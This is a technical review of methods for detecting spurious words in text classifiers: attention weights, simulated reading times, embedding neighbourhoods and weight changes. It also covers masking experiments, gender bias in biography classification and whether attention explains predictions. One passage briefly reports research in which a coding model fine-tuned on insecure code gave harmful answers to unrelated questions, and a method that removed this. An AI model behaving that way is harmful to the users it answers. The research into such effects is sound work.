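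It is harder to tell which part of the method produced the result. Wang and colleagues mention only one collection of biographies for this task, so it is unclear what they compared it with in step 2. They also don't say which synonyms they used for words like "ms.". The result may come mostly from the attention scores, with some help from the penalty for rare words, since gender words are common, making up 6.5% of the text.

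The list also suggests that Wang and colleagues did not use the published formula as written. "He" mostly occurs with one label and "she" with the other, so their average scores should have opposite signs and the formula should exclude one of them. Yet both words are in the top ten. Perhaps they ranked the words for each label separately.

The other four words count as errors in this test, but some may be shortcuts too, and a list of pronouns and titles can't show which. "Practices" appears in biographies that seem to follow a template, such as "Ms. X practices medicine in Memphis, TN". If a website used that template mainly for physicians, the word would predict the label without determining it, because surgeons also practice medicine. "Reviews" and "favorite" might come from websites where patients rate doctors. It is hard to see how "been" could be causal.

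The list also leaves out some words that reveal gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles from biographies in 21 occupations, with equal numbers of men and women in each, and trained classifiers to predict the person's gender from the remaining text. A classifier based on word counts was right 65.5% of the time and a recurrent neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The network gave the most attention to "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female".

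They also found that a network trained to predict occupations attended more to "women" when the pronouns and titles were missing, which suggests that it used the word as a substitute for them. But "women" can also describe a doctor's specialty, and then it may be a causal token.

Studies of job applications have found the same problem with newer models. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, a 2026 paper on German résumés written by language models, reports that gender was still recoverable after the researchers anonymized the text and made its wording gender-neutral. For résumés written by Qwen 8B, where the signal was weaker, a classifier identified the gender 67% of the time. The words it used included "Sport" and "ergebnisorientiert" ("goal-oriented"), neither of which is an obvious gender word. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested whether such clues affect hiring decisions. When two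 anonymized résumés differed only in the language the applicant spoke, all four models chose the version associated with Chinese most often, although none of the jobs explicitly required a language.

### Masking the gender words

Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when the classifier can't see the words they had identified. They did this in three ways:

- **Masking at training time:** they hid the words in the training texts and trained a new model, which then read the test texts in full.
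- **Masking at test time:** they kept the original model and hid the words only in the texts it had to classify.
- **Masking at both times:** they trained a new model without the words and also hid them in the test texts.

The table gives the accuracy for the biographies, in percent.

| Masking | Men | Women | Gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.02 | 99.50 | 5.48 | 97.46 |
| Test time | 92.28 | 96.36 | 4.08 | 94.84 |
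| Training time | 93.26 | 92.40 | 0.86 | 92.66 |
| Both | 94.46 | 99.06 | 4.60 | 97.34 |

Training-time masking reduced the gap from 5.48 points to 0.86, which led Wang and colleagues to conclude that masking makes the model fairer. But the gap shrank because the model got worse at classifying women. Its accuracy fell by 7.1 points for women and 0.8 for men.

The last row makes the fairness claim more doubtful. The models in the last two rows were both trained on masked texts, and differ only in whether the gender words were also masked in the test texts. Accuracy for women was 6.7 points lower when the words were visible, though they should have made little difference if masking during training had taught the model to ignore them. De-Arteaga and colleagues found something similar with their recurrent network. When "she" appeared in the test texts, a network trained without the word gave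 it much more attention than one trained with it. They attributed this to the word vectors, which let a network learn about words missing from its training texts. BERT's original training also included "she".

The accuracy gap between men and women is a poor measure of whether a model uses gender. In the invented data above, nearly all the women are physicians and most of the men are surgeons. A classifier that ignored gender but correctly labeled 99% of physicians and 94% of surgeons would therefore be 99.0% accurate for women and 94.8% accurate for men. This gap of 4.1 points is close to the result for masking at both times.

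The overall accuracy for women also doesn't show how well the model classifies female surgeons, whom the shortcut is most likely to harm. A model that called every woman a physician would be right about 99% of the women in the invented data but wrong about every female surgeon. Wang and colleagues do not report results for female surgeons separately, but De-Arteaga and colleagues do. Their word-count classifier, applied to the full set of occupations, recognized 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons.

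A more direct test is to change only the gender words. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and swapped the other gender words, between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions changed, depending on the classifier. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) describes a related test of Llama-3.1-8B, a larger and newer model, on biographies from the same collection. The researchers changed only the first name and did not fine-tune the model. The model identified an occupation more often when the name matched that occupation's gender stereotype.

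Masking can also fail because the masks carry information. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) is about estimating how one property of a text, such as its sentiment, affects readers. It gives the example of a dataset in which every text with the property contains one word from the list and the other texts contain none. After masking, a model can identify the property just by checking for a mask. Similarly, if women's biographies repeated "Ms. X" more often than men's repeated "Mr. X", the number of masks would be a clue to gender. Neubrander and colleagues therefore prefer to mask during training and use the full text afterward. They prove that this can avoid the problem in some datasets, but they do not guarantee it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the same arrangement gave the lowest accuracy of the four tested.

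### Masking words in reviews

The biographies that Wang and colleagues used for testing presumably had the same gender imbalance as the training data, so the shortcut still worked. A better test of whether a word is spurious uses out-of-distribution data, where the shortcut should stop working. A model trained without the masked words should do better on a new kind of review if those words are spurious, and worse if they are causal.

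Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on film (SST-2), kitchen or electronics reviews and tested each on the other kinds. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

| Trained on → tested on | No masking | Test time | Training time | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → Kitchen | 87.43 | 87.50 | 87.72 | 87.76 |
| SST-2 → Electronics | 84.30 | 83.96 | 84.13 | 83.74 |
| Kitchen → SST-2 | 71.45 | 71.56 | 72.82 | 72.82 |
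| Kitchen → Electronics | 98.22 | 98.07 | 98.60 | 98.62 |
| Electronics → SST-2 | 73.05 | 72.94 | 74.08 | 74.08 |
| Electronics → Kitchen | 98.79 | 98.77 | 98.79 | 98.80 |

The largest gain was about 1.4 points, from 71.45% to 72.82%, for the kitchen classifier on film reviews. The film percentages fit a test set of 872 sentences, the size of the usual SST validation set, so this gain is about 12 sentences. The electronics classifier gained one point on film reviews. The other gains were below half a point, and the film classifier got slightly worse on electronics reviews. Wang and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, and two runs on identical data could differ by as much as some of these changes.

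They also tested the kitchen classifier on reviews that contained the masked words. Training-time masking corrected 24% of the original model's errors on these reviews. But accuracy on them stayed at 99.15%, so the model trained with masking must have made about as many new errors as it corrected.

Wang and colleagues masked only words that the annotators had confirmed, which excluded most of the top film words, so even a large improvement would not have shown that attention alone can find shortcuts. They also didn't mask equally common random words for comparison, so we can't tell how much of each change came from masking shortcuts in particular.

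### Why removing a spurious word can do harm

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that removing a truly spurious word can reduce accuracy, even when the remaining information fully determines the answer.

In their simplest example, the correct answer is *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂, and the spurious feature is *s* = *z*₁ + α*z*₂. The only training example has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0, so *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and Khani and Liang assume that training finds the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without *s*, the model predicts 2*z*₁ and ignores *z*₂, because *z*₂ is 0 in the training example. With *s*, the model splits the weight equally between *z*₁ and *s* and predicts *z*₁ + *s*, which equals 2*z*₁ + α*z*₂.

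Suppose a new case has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 1, so the correct answer is 4. The model without *s* predicts 2. If α is 1.5, the model with *s* predicts 3.5, which is much closer. If α is −1, it predicts 1, which is worse. The spurious feature helps when it relates to the unseen feature in a similar way to the correct answer. This can be true for one group of people but not another, so removing the feature can help one group and harm the other.

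Khani and Liang found such differences in real data. They trained a small neural network to tell from photographs whether celebrities were wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. Removing the information about earrings lowered overall accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. But accuracy rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for people wearing earrings but no lipstick, and fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for people wearing both. The corresponding groups in the biographies would be female surgeons, who break the correlation, and female physicians, who follow it.

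They also replaced 17 identity words, such as "gay", in a toxic comment classifier. Accuracy on non-toxic comments containing "gay" rose by 19 points, while accuracy on toxic ones fell by 40. Some of that loss may reflect bad labels, since annotators had marked "username is gay" as toxic.

Removing one spurious feature can also make a model rely more on another. When Khani and Liang removed hair color from the lipstick data, the network became more sensitive to earrings. The same effect may explain why De-Arteaga and colleagues' network relied on "women" after they removed the pronouns. These effects should shrink as the training data grow. Khani and Liang used only 500 to 1,000 labelled examples, so their figures probably overstate the risk for a BERT model trained on 17,629 biographies.

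### Newer alternatives to deleting words

Recent methods mostly try to weaken a model's reliance on certain words without deleting them. In *DBR*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained BERT to give similar predictions for a text with and without its most influential words, which they chose by integrated gradients. Because those words might be causal, they masked them more often when a second model could confidently guess the label from those words alone. Accuracy on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat shortcuts, rose from 62.4% to 68.6%, and accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stayed at 84.5%. Always masking the selected words gave 67.4% and 83.9%. On one fact-checking test, selective masking gained four points, while constant masking brought no improvement.

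*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to make hate speech classifiers fairer, and none improved every measure. Adding copies of the training texts with the identity words swapped made BERT's predictions change much less when racial terms were swapped, but the gap between racial groups in the share of toxic comments it missed grew from 10.0 to 18.5. Penalizing the model during training for relying on identity words consistently reduced that gap, usually with little or no loss of accuracy.

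*UNMASK* reports a similar trade-off. The researchers used automatically discovered patterns to retrain BERT's output layer on balanced groups of comments. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. They also used the same patterns with another training method. Compared with a model trained with a simple list of insults, the resulting model did better on non-toxic comments about all eight identity groups and worse on toxic comments about all eight.

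## Sorting attended words by human reading, by the pretrained model, or by a second classifier

Wang and colleagues needed restaurant reviews to find the shortcuts in film reviews, but many tasks have only one dataset. Three later studies instead compared the fine-tuned model with simulated reading times, the same language model before fine-tuning, or a second model with no training on the task. None of these methods needs hand-labelled words, but each relies on an assumption that fails for some ordinary words.

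### Comparing attention with reading times

Ren and Xiong (2023), in *HuaSLIM*, assumed that people spend little time on words that don't help them understand a text. If a model attends strongly to a word that people read quickly, the word is probably a shortcut.

They began with local mutual information, a statistic that is high for words that are common in texts with a certain label and rarer elsewhere. For a word *t* and a label *y*, it is:

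p(*t*, *y*) × log(p(*y* | *t*) / p(*y*))

The probabilities normally come from word counts, but Ren and Xiong used sums of the last layer's attention weights from [CLS]. So p(*t*, *y*) is the share of all attention that falls on *t* in texts labelled *y*, p(*y* | *t*) is the share of the attention on *t* that comes from those texts, and p(*y*) is the share of all attention that comes from those texts.

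Suppose a dataset has 1,000 film reviews, half of them positive. The weights from [CLS] add up to 1 in each review, so the total attention is 1,000 and p(positive) is 0.5. If "good" gets 50 units of attention in positive reviews and 12.5 in negative ones, p(*t*, *y*) is 0.05 and p(*y* | *t*) is 50/62.5 = 0.8. The score is 0.05 × log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.024.

Ren and Xiong then computed the same score from reading times. Because eye-tracking studies are expensive, they used E-Z Reader, which simulates how long people look at each word. They rescaled both sets of scores to between 0 and 1 and ranked the words by (model − human)/model, which they called the shortcut degree.

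The next table continues the example with invented numbers. All four words get 80% of their attention and 80% of their reading time in positive reviews. A fifth word, "is", occurs equally in both kinds of review, so it scores 0, the bottom of each scale.

| Word | Share of attention | Share of reading time | Model score | Human score | Shortcut degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.050 | 0.020 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
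| film | 0.040 | 0.016 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| superb | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.60 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Spielberg | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.80 | 1.00 | −0.25 |

The method classifies "film" and "superb" correctly, but it wrongly marks "good" as a shortcut and fails to mark "Spielberg" as one. "Good" and "film" are common words that people read quickly, while "superb" and "Spielberg" are rarer and take longer to read.

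E-Z Reader's formula explains the difference. *Prediction in reading* (Wong, Reichle and Veldre, 2024) describes a version in which readers sometimes guess a word from its context and need no time for the first stage of identifying it. Otherwise this stage takes 124 − 11.1 × log(frequency) − 76 × predictability milliseconds. With natural logs and predictability set to zero, a word with a frequency of 1,000 takes 47 milliseconds and a word with a frequency of 1 takes 124. The formula does not include the task or the label, so a word takes equally long whether or not it matters to the classification.

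The label has less influence on the ranking than the use of mutual information suggests. Suppose a word gets the same attention, *a*, and the same reading time, *r*, each time it occurs. Then p(*y* | *t*) is the same in both scores, and if p(*y*) is also the same in both, the log terms are equal. If the lowest score on each scale is 0, the shortcut degree becomes 1 − *kr*/*a*, where *k* is the same for every word. Attention varies between sentences, but to the extent that this approximation holds, the ranking only compares reading time with attention.

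### What the method found in sentence pairs

Ren and Xiong published two lists of the highest-scoring tokens for the "contradiction" label in MNLI, one from the model and one from human reading. The model and human scores differed by at most 0.06 for the seven tokens that appear in both lists. They were 1.00 and 0.94 for "no", 0.83 and 0.79 for "not", and 0.71 and 0.67 for the full stop. Word counts probably dominate both scores, and small errors in the simulated reading times could change the ranking.

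After the comparison, the full stop moved from third place to first, and "is" and "only" entered the top eight. Ren and Xiong considered this an improvement because these tokens carry little meaning. But "no", "not" and "never" took second to fourth place. *UNMASK* confirms that the odds of the contradiction label in MNLI are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present. This does not make the word spurious, because it can create the contradiction, as it does between "The shop opens on Sundays" and "The shop never opens on Sundays".

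Negation is a clear exception to the assumption about reading. People skip about one word in three on a first reading, according to *Individual differences in word skipping during reading in English as L2*, and they skip short, common and predictable words most often. A reader may spend almost no time on "not" and still understand that it reverses the sentence's meaning.

Eye-tracking data support the same conclusion. In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) used gaze recordings of 12 people judging the sentiment of 400 film-review sentences and looking for relations between people and things in Wikipedia sentences. E-Z Reader predicted the readers' gaze well, especially on the film reviews, so it simulates reading reasonably well. But the words people look at longest are not necessarily the ones that determine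 the label.

Brandl and colleagues gave a fine-tuned BERT the words of each sentence one at a time, starting with those a given method ranked most important, and recorded the probability of the correct label. For film reviews, ranking words by scores from small networks trained only on the task worked better than ranking them by human reading times. One of these networks often ranked an adjective first, while the reading times more often ranked a noun first. Adjectives like "good" and "dull" express much of the sentiment in a review, so reading times seem a poor guide to causal words in this task.

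They also found that average attention in BERT's last layer had little or no correlation with human gaze, and that fine-tuning did not bring the two closer. A mismatch between attention and reading time is therefore normal and can't be strong evidence that the model has learned a shortcut.

### Does HuaSLIM make models more robust?

HuaSLIM also includes a training method. Ren and Xiong first fine-tuned a "teacher" model and used it to find shortcut words. They then trained a "student" of the same design to match both the correct labels and the teacher's predicted probabilities. When a text contained many suspected shortcuts, they made the teacher's probabilities less extreme so the student would not become confident on that text. They also added an attention layer to the student and trained it to match the simulated reading times.

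They tested this on three tasks, each with ordinary and out-of-distribution data. The first uses MNLI and HANS, described in earlier sections. The second, FEVER, is to decide whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. Its Symmetric test sets remove the correlation between words such as "not" and the "refutes" label. The third is to decide whether two questions from Quora are duplicates. Its harder test, PAWS, contains pairs with mostly the same words in a different order. The table shows accuracy in percent.

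| Test data | BERT | BERT with HuaSLIM | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with HuaSLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.2 | 84.7 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| HANS | 61.5 | 70.1 | 68.3 | 75.5 |
| FEVER | 85.2 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 87.1 |
| Symmetric, version 1 | 55.3 | 61.7 | 57.4 | 63.7 |
| PAWS, duplicates | 85.2 | 91.0 | 87.1 | 91.5 |
| PAWS, non-duplicates | 23.2 | 52.7 | 30.5 | 56.1 |

The gains on the harder tests are large, with no loss on the ordinary data shown, but they combine the effects of several changes. When Ren and Xiong skipped the comparison with human reading and used the model's attention scores directly, BERT's accuracy was 66.3% on HANS and 39.7% on the PAWS non-duplicates, so the comparison added about 4 points on HANS and 13 on PAWS.

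To check the detected words more directly, Ren and Xiong masked the top 5% of words from each method's list, retrained an ordinary BERT and tested it on the out-of-distribution data.

| Words masked in training | HANS | Symmetric, version 2 | PAWS, non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 63.1 | 23.2 |
| By word counts | 62.7 | 64.1 | 35.7 |
| By the model's attention-based score | 64.5 | 65.3 | 37.8 |
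| By the reading-time score | 64.0 | 64.6 | 37.2 |
| By shortcut degree | 65.1 | 67.5 | 40.7 |

Shortcut degree gave the best results, but it beat the model's own score by only 0.6 points on HANS and 2 to 3 points on the other two. Masking the words with the highest reading-time scores helped nearly as much, even though those words should be the most causal if the assumption is right. Ren and Xiong did not try masking random words of similar frequency, so some of the gain may come from masking common words in general.

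HANS and PAWS also test a word list only indirectly, because they target models that rely on heavy word overlap between two sentences, which no single word creates. Removing "not" from the training data could improve a model's scores on both and still make it worse at recognizing ordinary contradictions.

Ren and Xiong say that spurious correlations cannot causally affect a model's predictions. They confuse the prediction with the true label. If shortcuts could not change predictions, there would be no reason to mask them during training.

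### Comparing a word's neighbours before and after fine-tuning

*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares a fine-tuned model with the original language model. Its score could help sort the words a model attends to, although the paper did not use attention weights.

A language model represents words as vectors, and words with similar uses tend to have similar vectors. Chew and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning moves the vectors of spurious words toward those of causal words. If "movie" occurs mostly in negative reviews, for example, its vector may become more like the vector of "disappointing".

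To test this, they selected Amazon reviews so that every training review containing "book" was positive and every one containing "movie" was negative. They also selected online comments so that "people" appeared only in toxic ones. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on these texts, then fed it each word in its vocabulary separately and averaged the last layer's output to get a vector for the word. A word's neighbours are the words whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to its own.

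Before fine-tuning, the neighbours of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterward they included "flawed" and "disappointing". The neighbours of "book" changed from words such as "store" and "library" to words such as "perfect" and "remarkable".

The spurious score measures how much the sentiment of the neighbours has changed. Chew and colleagues took a word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning and entered each one into a reference classifier, *f*\*, trained on data without the artificial correlation. With *K* = 100, the score is:

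(1/*K*) × Σ |*f*\*(neighbour *i* before) − *f*\*(neighbour *i* after)|

Here *f*\* gives the probability of one of the two labels, such as "positive". Suppose we use only two neighbours. If "film" and "music" have probabilities of 50% and 55%, and "flawed" and "disappointing" have 5% and 3%, the differences are 45 and 52 points, and the score is their average, 48.5.

In the experiment, "movie" scored 67.4 and "people" scored 28.7. "Film", which had no artificial correlation with a label, scored 0.03. When Chew and colleagues trained on data without the correlations, the scores of "movie" and "people" fell to 0.09 and 2.79.

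The formula is flawed because it compares neighbours by rank. Suppose a word's two nearest neighbours are "good" (90%) and "bad" (10%), and fine-tuning only reverses their order. The word's score is 80, even though its neighbours are the same. Comparing the average probabilities of the two groups would avoid this, but it could miss cases where positive and negative changes cancel out.

### Are the words that move spurious?

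The same pattern appeared without artificial correlations. In SST-2, 92% of the training examples containing "Spielberg" were positive. Before fine-tuning, the name's neighbours were mostly similar-looking words and surnames, such as "spiegel" and "goldberg". Afterward, they included "exquisite" and "remarkable". In the toxic comment data, the neighbours of "Canada" changed from the names of other countries to words such as "hypocrisy" and "ridiculous".

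Chew and colleagues ranked the words in each dataset by spurious score and asked three annotators whether each top word was causally related to the labels. The table shows the share of these words that the annotators considered spurious, with the SST-2 results of Wang and colleagues for comparison.

| Method and data | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chew and colleagues, SST-2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
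| Chew and colleagues, toxic comments | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Chew and colleagues, Amazon | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Wang and colleagues, SST-2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

The comparison is loose because the two groups used different models, annotators and questions. Wang and colleagues showed annotators sentences containing each word, while the question that Chew and colleagues published includes only the word and two examples, "amazing" and "computer".

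The annotators judged about half of the words that moved the most to be causal. A random selection of words would probably have contained a larger share of spurious ones. The score seems good at finding words that became strongly associated with a label during fine-tuning, but these can include causal words.

The method's weak point is its assumption that causal words already have neighbours with the right sentiment before fine-tuning, so that only spurious words need to move. But a general language model may place "empty" near "full" and "average" near "total". A classifier should learn that an "empty" plot or an "average" meal is a complaint, and learning this could give both words high scores. Both are in the published list of spurious Amazon words, along with "flashy". The SST-2 list includes "not" and "problem".

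The method can also miss shortcuts. For the real datasets, Chew and colleagues had no unbiased data to train a reference classifier, so they used the fine-tuned model they were checking. If that model had learned to treat every country name as a sign of toxicity, it would give high probabilities to "Spain" and "Australia" as well as to the insults that replaced them, so "Canada" would get a low score. Chew and colleagues also acknowledge that the method does not address biases the language model had before fine-tuning.

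A model can even learn a shortcut without moving any word vectors. Chew and colleagues tried several ways to keep the vectors near their original positions. The table shows three of their results on the artificial Amazon data, along with those of a model trained on unbiased reviews. The last column covers only reviews that contain "book" or "movie", from data without the artificial correlation.

| Training method | Accuracy on biased reviews | Accuracy on unbiased reviews |
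|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7 | 53.3 |
| Training only the output layer | 89.5 | 77.3 |
| Penalizing changes to the parameters | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| Training continuous prompts, with the model frozen | 94.2 | 92.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on unbiased data | 94.8 | 95.6 |

The large improvements suggest that moving the vectors is part of how RoBERTa learns the shortcut. But if only the output layer changes, every word has a spurious score of exactly 0, and accuracy still falls by 12 points when the correlation disappears. The output layer can learn to associate "movie" with negative reviews while the word's neighbours stay the same.

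### Looking for the shortcut in the weight changes

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, also used the pretrained model for comparison, but looked at its weights. They fine-tuned a model once, found the main direction in which each weight matrix had changed, and assumed these directions represented the spurious factor. They then fine-tuned the original model again while blocking changes in those directions.

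They prove that this works if the spurious factor has a similar effect in every training example, the real task is varied, and the factor is more surprising to the pretrained model than the task is. One experiment used a 32-billion-parameter coding model that had learned to write insecure code and, as a side effect, gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method removed the harmful answers and kept 98% of the performance on the coding task.

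The factors they studied, such as a malicious persona or a political slant, were present throughout the training set. A shortcut such as a director's name that occurs in a few film reviews would probably not determine the main direction of the weight changes. The method also does not produce a list of words.

### Comparing [CLS] attention in CausalBERT and DistilBERT

Li, Culotta and Mattei (2025) returned to attention weights in *Using Text-Based Causal Inference to Disentangle Factors Influencing Online Review Ratings*, but they asked a different question, namely how much a particular problem, such as bullying, lowers a school's average rating. Schools with bullying may also have poor administration, which could lower their ratings too. Poor administration would then be a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome.

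A confounder differs from a spurious token. "Administration" may point to an important reason for a school's low rating, so it can be a causal word for predicting the rating. It is a source of error only if we want to isolate the effect of bullying.

The researchers had 677,210 reviews of American schools. For each school, they used reviews with words such as "bullying" and "harassment" to decide whether bullying was present, then discarded those reviews and joined the others into one text. They gave this text to CausalBERT, built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The [CLS] vector feeds three outputs: the probability that the school has bullying, its expected rating without bullying, and its expected rating with bullying. The training loss is the squared error of the rating plus the error in predicting bullying, weighted by α. The difference between the two expected ratings, averaged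 over schools, is one estimate of bullying's effect on ratings.

To see which words CausalBERT used to adjust for confounders, Li and colleagues listed the words that received the most attention from [CLS], leaving out punctuation and very common words. They made the same list for plain DistilBERT and kept the words that appeared only in CausalBERT's list. They assumed that these words represent confounders.

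They tested this by adding a confounder. They inserted sentences about academic difficulties, such as hard exams, into the reviews of half the schools in each sample. They then selected schools so that the inserted text was related to bullying, with strength *p* between 0.5 and 0.9. When *p* is 0.9, bullying is present in 10% of the schools with inserted sentences and 90% of the others. When *p* is 0.5, it is present in half of each group.

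| Strength (*p*) | Terms found only by CausalBERT | Share from the inserted text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 0.667 |
| 0.8 | 37 | 0.622 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 0.053 |

At the two higher strengths, most of the terms came from the inserted sentences, including "exams", "semester" and "professor". At 0.5, only the word fragment "un" did, and the other terms included "horrible", "rude" and "bad". The inserted text is unrelated to bullying at 0.5, so it is not a confounder and should not appear in the list. Li and colleagues concluded that CausalBERT has more trouble finding confounders when confounding is weak, but the result supports the method more than they suggest.

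The test is still easy. The sentences came from five templates and seven phrases, and words such as "professor" are probably rare in reviews of primary and secondary schools. Parents describe poor administration in many ways, and these descriptions would be harder to detect.

It is also unclear how much of the difference between the two lists comes from adjusting for confounders. Li and colleagues compared a fine-tuned CausalBERT with a DistilBERT that had not learned the task, so fine-tuning of any kind might have produced the difference. A better comparison would use a DistilBERT fine-tuned only to predict ratings. Words that appeared only in CausalBERT's list would then be more likely to reflect its training to predict bullying.

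### A parallel check with integrated gradients

Li and colleagues also applied integrated gradients to each of CausalBERT's outputs. Integrated gradients show whether a word raises or lowers the output, whereas the attention list only shows that [CLS] attends to it. In the artificial data, schools with inserted sentences were less likely to have bullying when *p* was high. As expected, many of the words that most lowered the predicted probability of bullying came from those sentences, and the share that did fell steadily as *p* decreased. Both methods therefore detected the inserted confounder, although Li and colleagues did not report how closely the two word lists matched.

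For the original reviews, they reported integrated gradients but no [CLS] comparison. "Horrible", "terrible" and "rude" raised the predicted probability of bullying, while "caring" and "happy" lowered it. After adjustment, the estimated effect on a school's rating shrank from −0.26 to −0.16 standard units for bullying and from 0.87 to 0.66 for good academic performance.

The attention comparison might not have worked as well on these reviews. CausalBERT predicted the five school topics with accuracies between 53% and 65%, which suggests weak to moderate confounding. In the artificial data, accuracies in this range corresponded to confounding strengths of up to about 0.7, but the published word lists cover only strengths of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9.

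The subtraction can also remove a real confounder. If plain DistilBERT already gives "principal" a lot of attention, the word will be in both lists and disappear from the result, even if poor leadership contributes to both bullying and low ratings.

The comparison could make the opposite error with "terrible." A parent whose child was bullied may call the school terrible without mentioning the bullying. The word is then a consequence of the bullying, but CausalBERT could use it to predict both the bullying and the rating, and the comparison would list it as a confounder. Adjusting for it would remove part of the effect that Li and colleagues wanted to measure.

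## Do the words a model attends to drive its prediction?

Wang and colleagues, Ren and Xiong, and Li, Culotta and Mattei all treated a large attention weight as a sign that the model relied on a word. If that assumption is wrong, sorting the highest-scoring words into causal and spurious ones does little to show which kind the model relies on. Three pairs of researchers tested the assumption in 2019 and disagreed about what their results meant. Later studies found further problems specific to transformers such as BERT.

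### Comparing attention with gradients and word removal

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) noted that researchers often assumed the most attended words were responsible for a model's output, but that nobody seemed to have formally tested this. They reasoned that if the assumption were true, attention should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different attention weights should lead to different predictions.

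Jain and Wallace mostly used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text once in each direction and produces a vector for every word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and an output layer turns the average into a prediction. For each text, they ranked the words by attention, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they removed the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.34 means the rankings agree on 67% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

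The table shows the average τ for six of their tasks. Where there are two numbers, each is for one label. The last column is for a model without the recurrent network, so each word's vector depends only on that word.

| Texts | Attention and gradients | Attention and word removal | Attention and gradients, simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
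| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Newsgroup posts (baseball or hockey) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| News articles (world or business) | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| Hospital records (diabetes or not) | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Hospital records (type of anemia) | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.81, 0.81 |

Attention in the BiLSTM agreed only weakly with the other measures, and hardly at all on the newsgroup posts. Agreement was much better in the simpler model. This may be because the BiLSTM's vector at the position of a word such as "good" also contains information from the rest of the sentence, so attention on that position is not just attention on "good".

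These numbers may make attention look worse than it is. Most words in a long review hardly matter, so their order is mostly noise, and a researcher who wants the ten most important words doesn't need the rest in the right order. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this but pointed out that the same noise should have affected the agreement between gradients and word removal, which was higher by more than 0.2 on average.

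### Changing the attention weights

To test whether different weights would change the prediction, Jain and Wallace randomly reassigned each text's weights among its words 100 times. The output often changed very little, even when one word had received most of the attention. In one example, a reviewer called a film a waste of time, and the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Most of the attention was on "waste", but shuffling the weights changed the probability by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace also found a set of weights that focused on "was" and gave the same prediction.

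But a change of 0.006 is larger than it sounds. A classifier computes a score and then converts it to a probability, and near 0 or 1 a large change in the score has little effect on the probability. Going from 0.010 to 0.016 takes the same change in the score as going from 0.50 to 0.62. Shuffling can therefore seem to have little effect just because the model was confident.

For each text, Jain and Wallace also searched for attention weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. They often found weights that differed from the originals by nearly the maximum possible amount. The main exception was the hospital records in which the model detected diabetes. A few words strongly indicate the disease, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction. Attention may be equally informative about a shortcut if the model relies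 on only one or two words and nothing else in the text supports the same label.

### Removing words until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set the largest attention weights to zero instead of rearranging them. They rescaled the remaining weights so they added up to 1 and checked whether the predicted category changed. Their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of film, product and business reviews.

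Some of these models combined the words into sentence vectors and then attended to the sentences. Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention layer, so in these models they removed whole sentences. In 8.7% of the Yahoo texts, 12.2% of the IMDB reviews, 7.6% of the Amazon reviews and 8.9% of the Yelp reviews, removing the most attended sentence changed the decision but removing a random one did not. In 84% to 90% of the texts, neither removal changed the decision.

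This doesn't prove that the models ignored the most attended sentence. If a reviewer calls a film dull in three sentences, a model can use all three and still give the same answer without one of them. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items in order of attention weight, highest first, until the decision changed. They compared this with removing items in random order and in order of the gradient, which measures how quickly the decision score changes with each attention weight.

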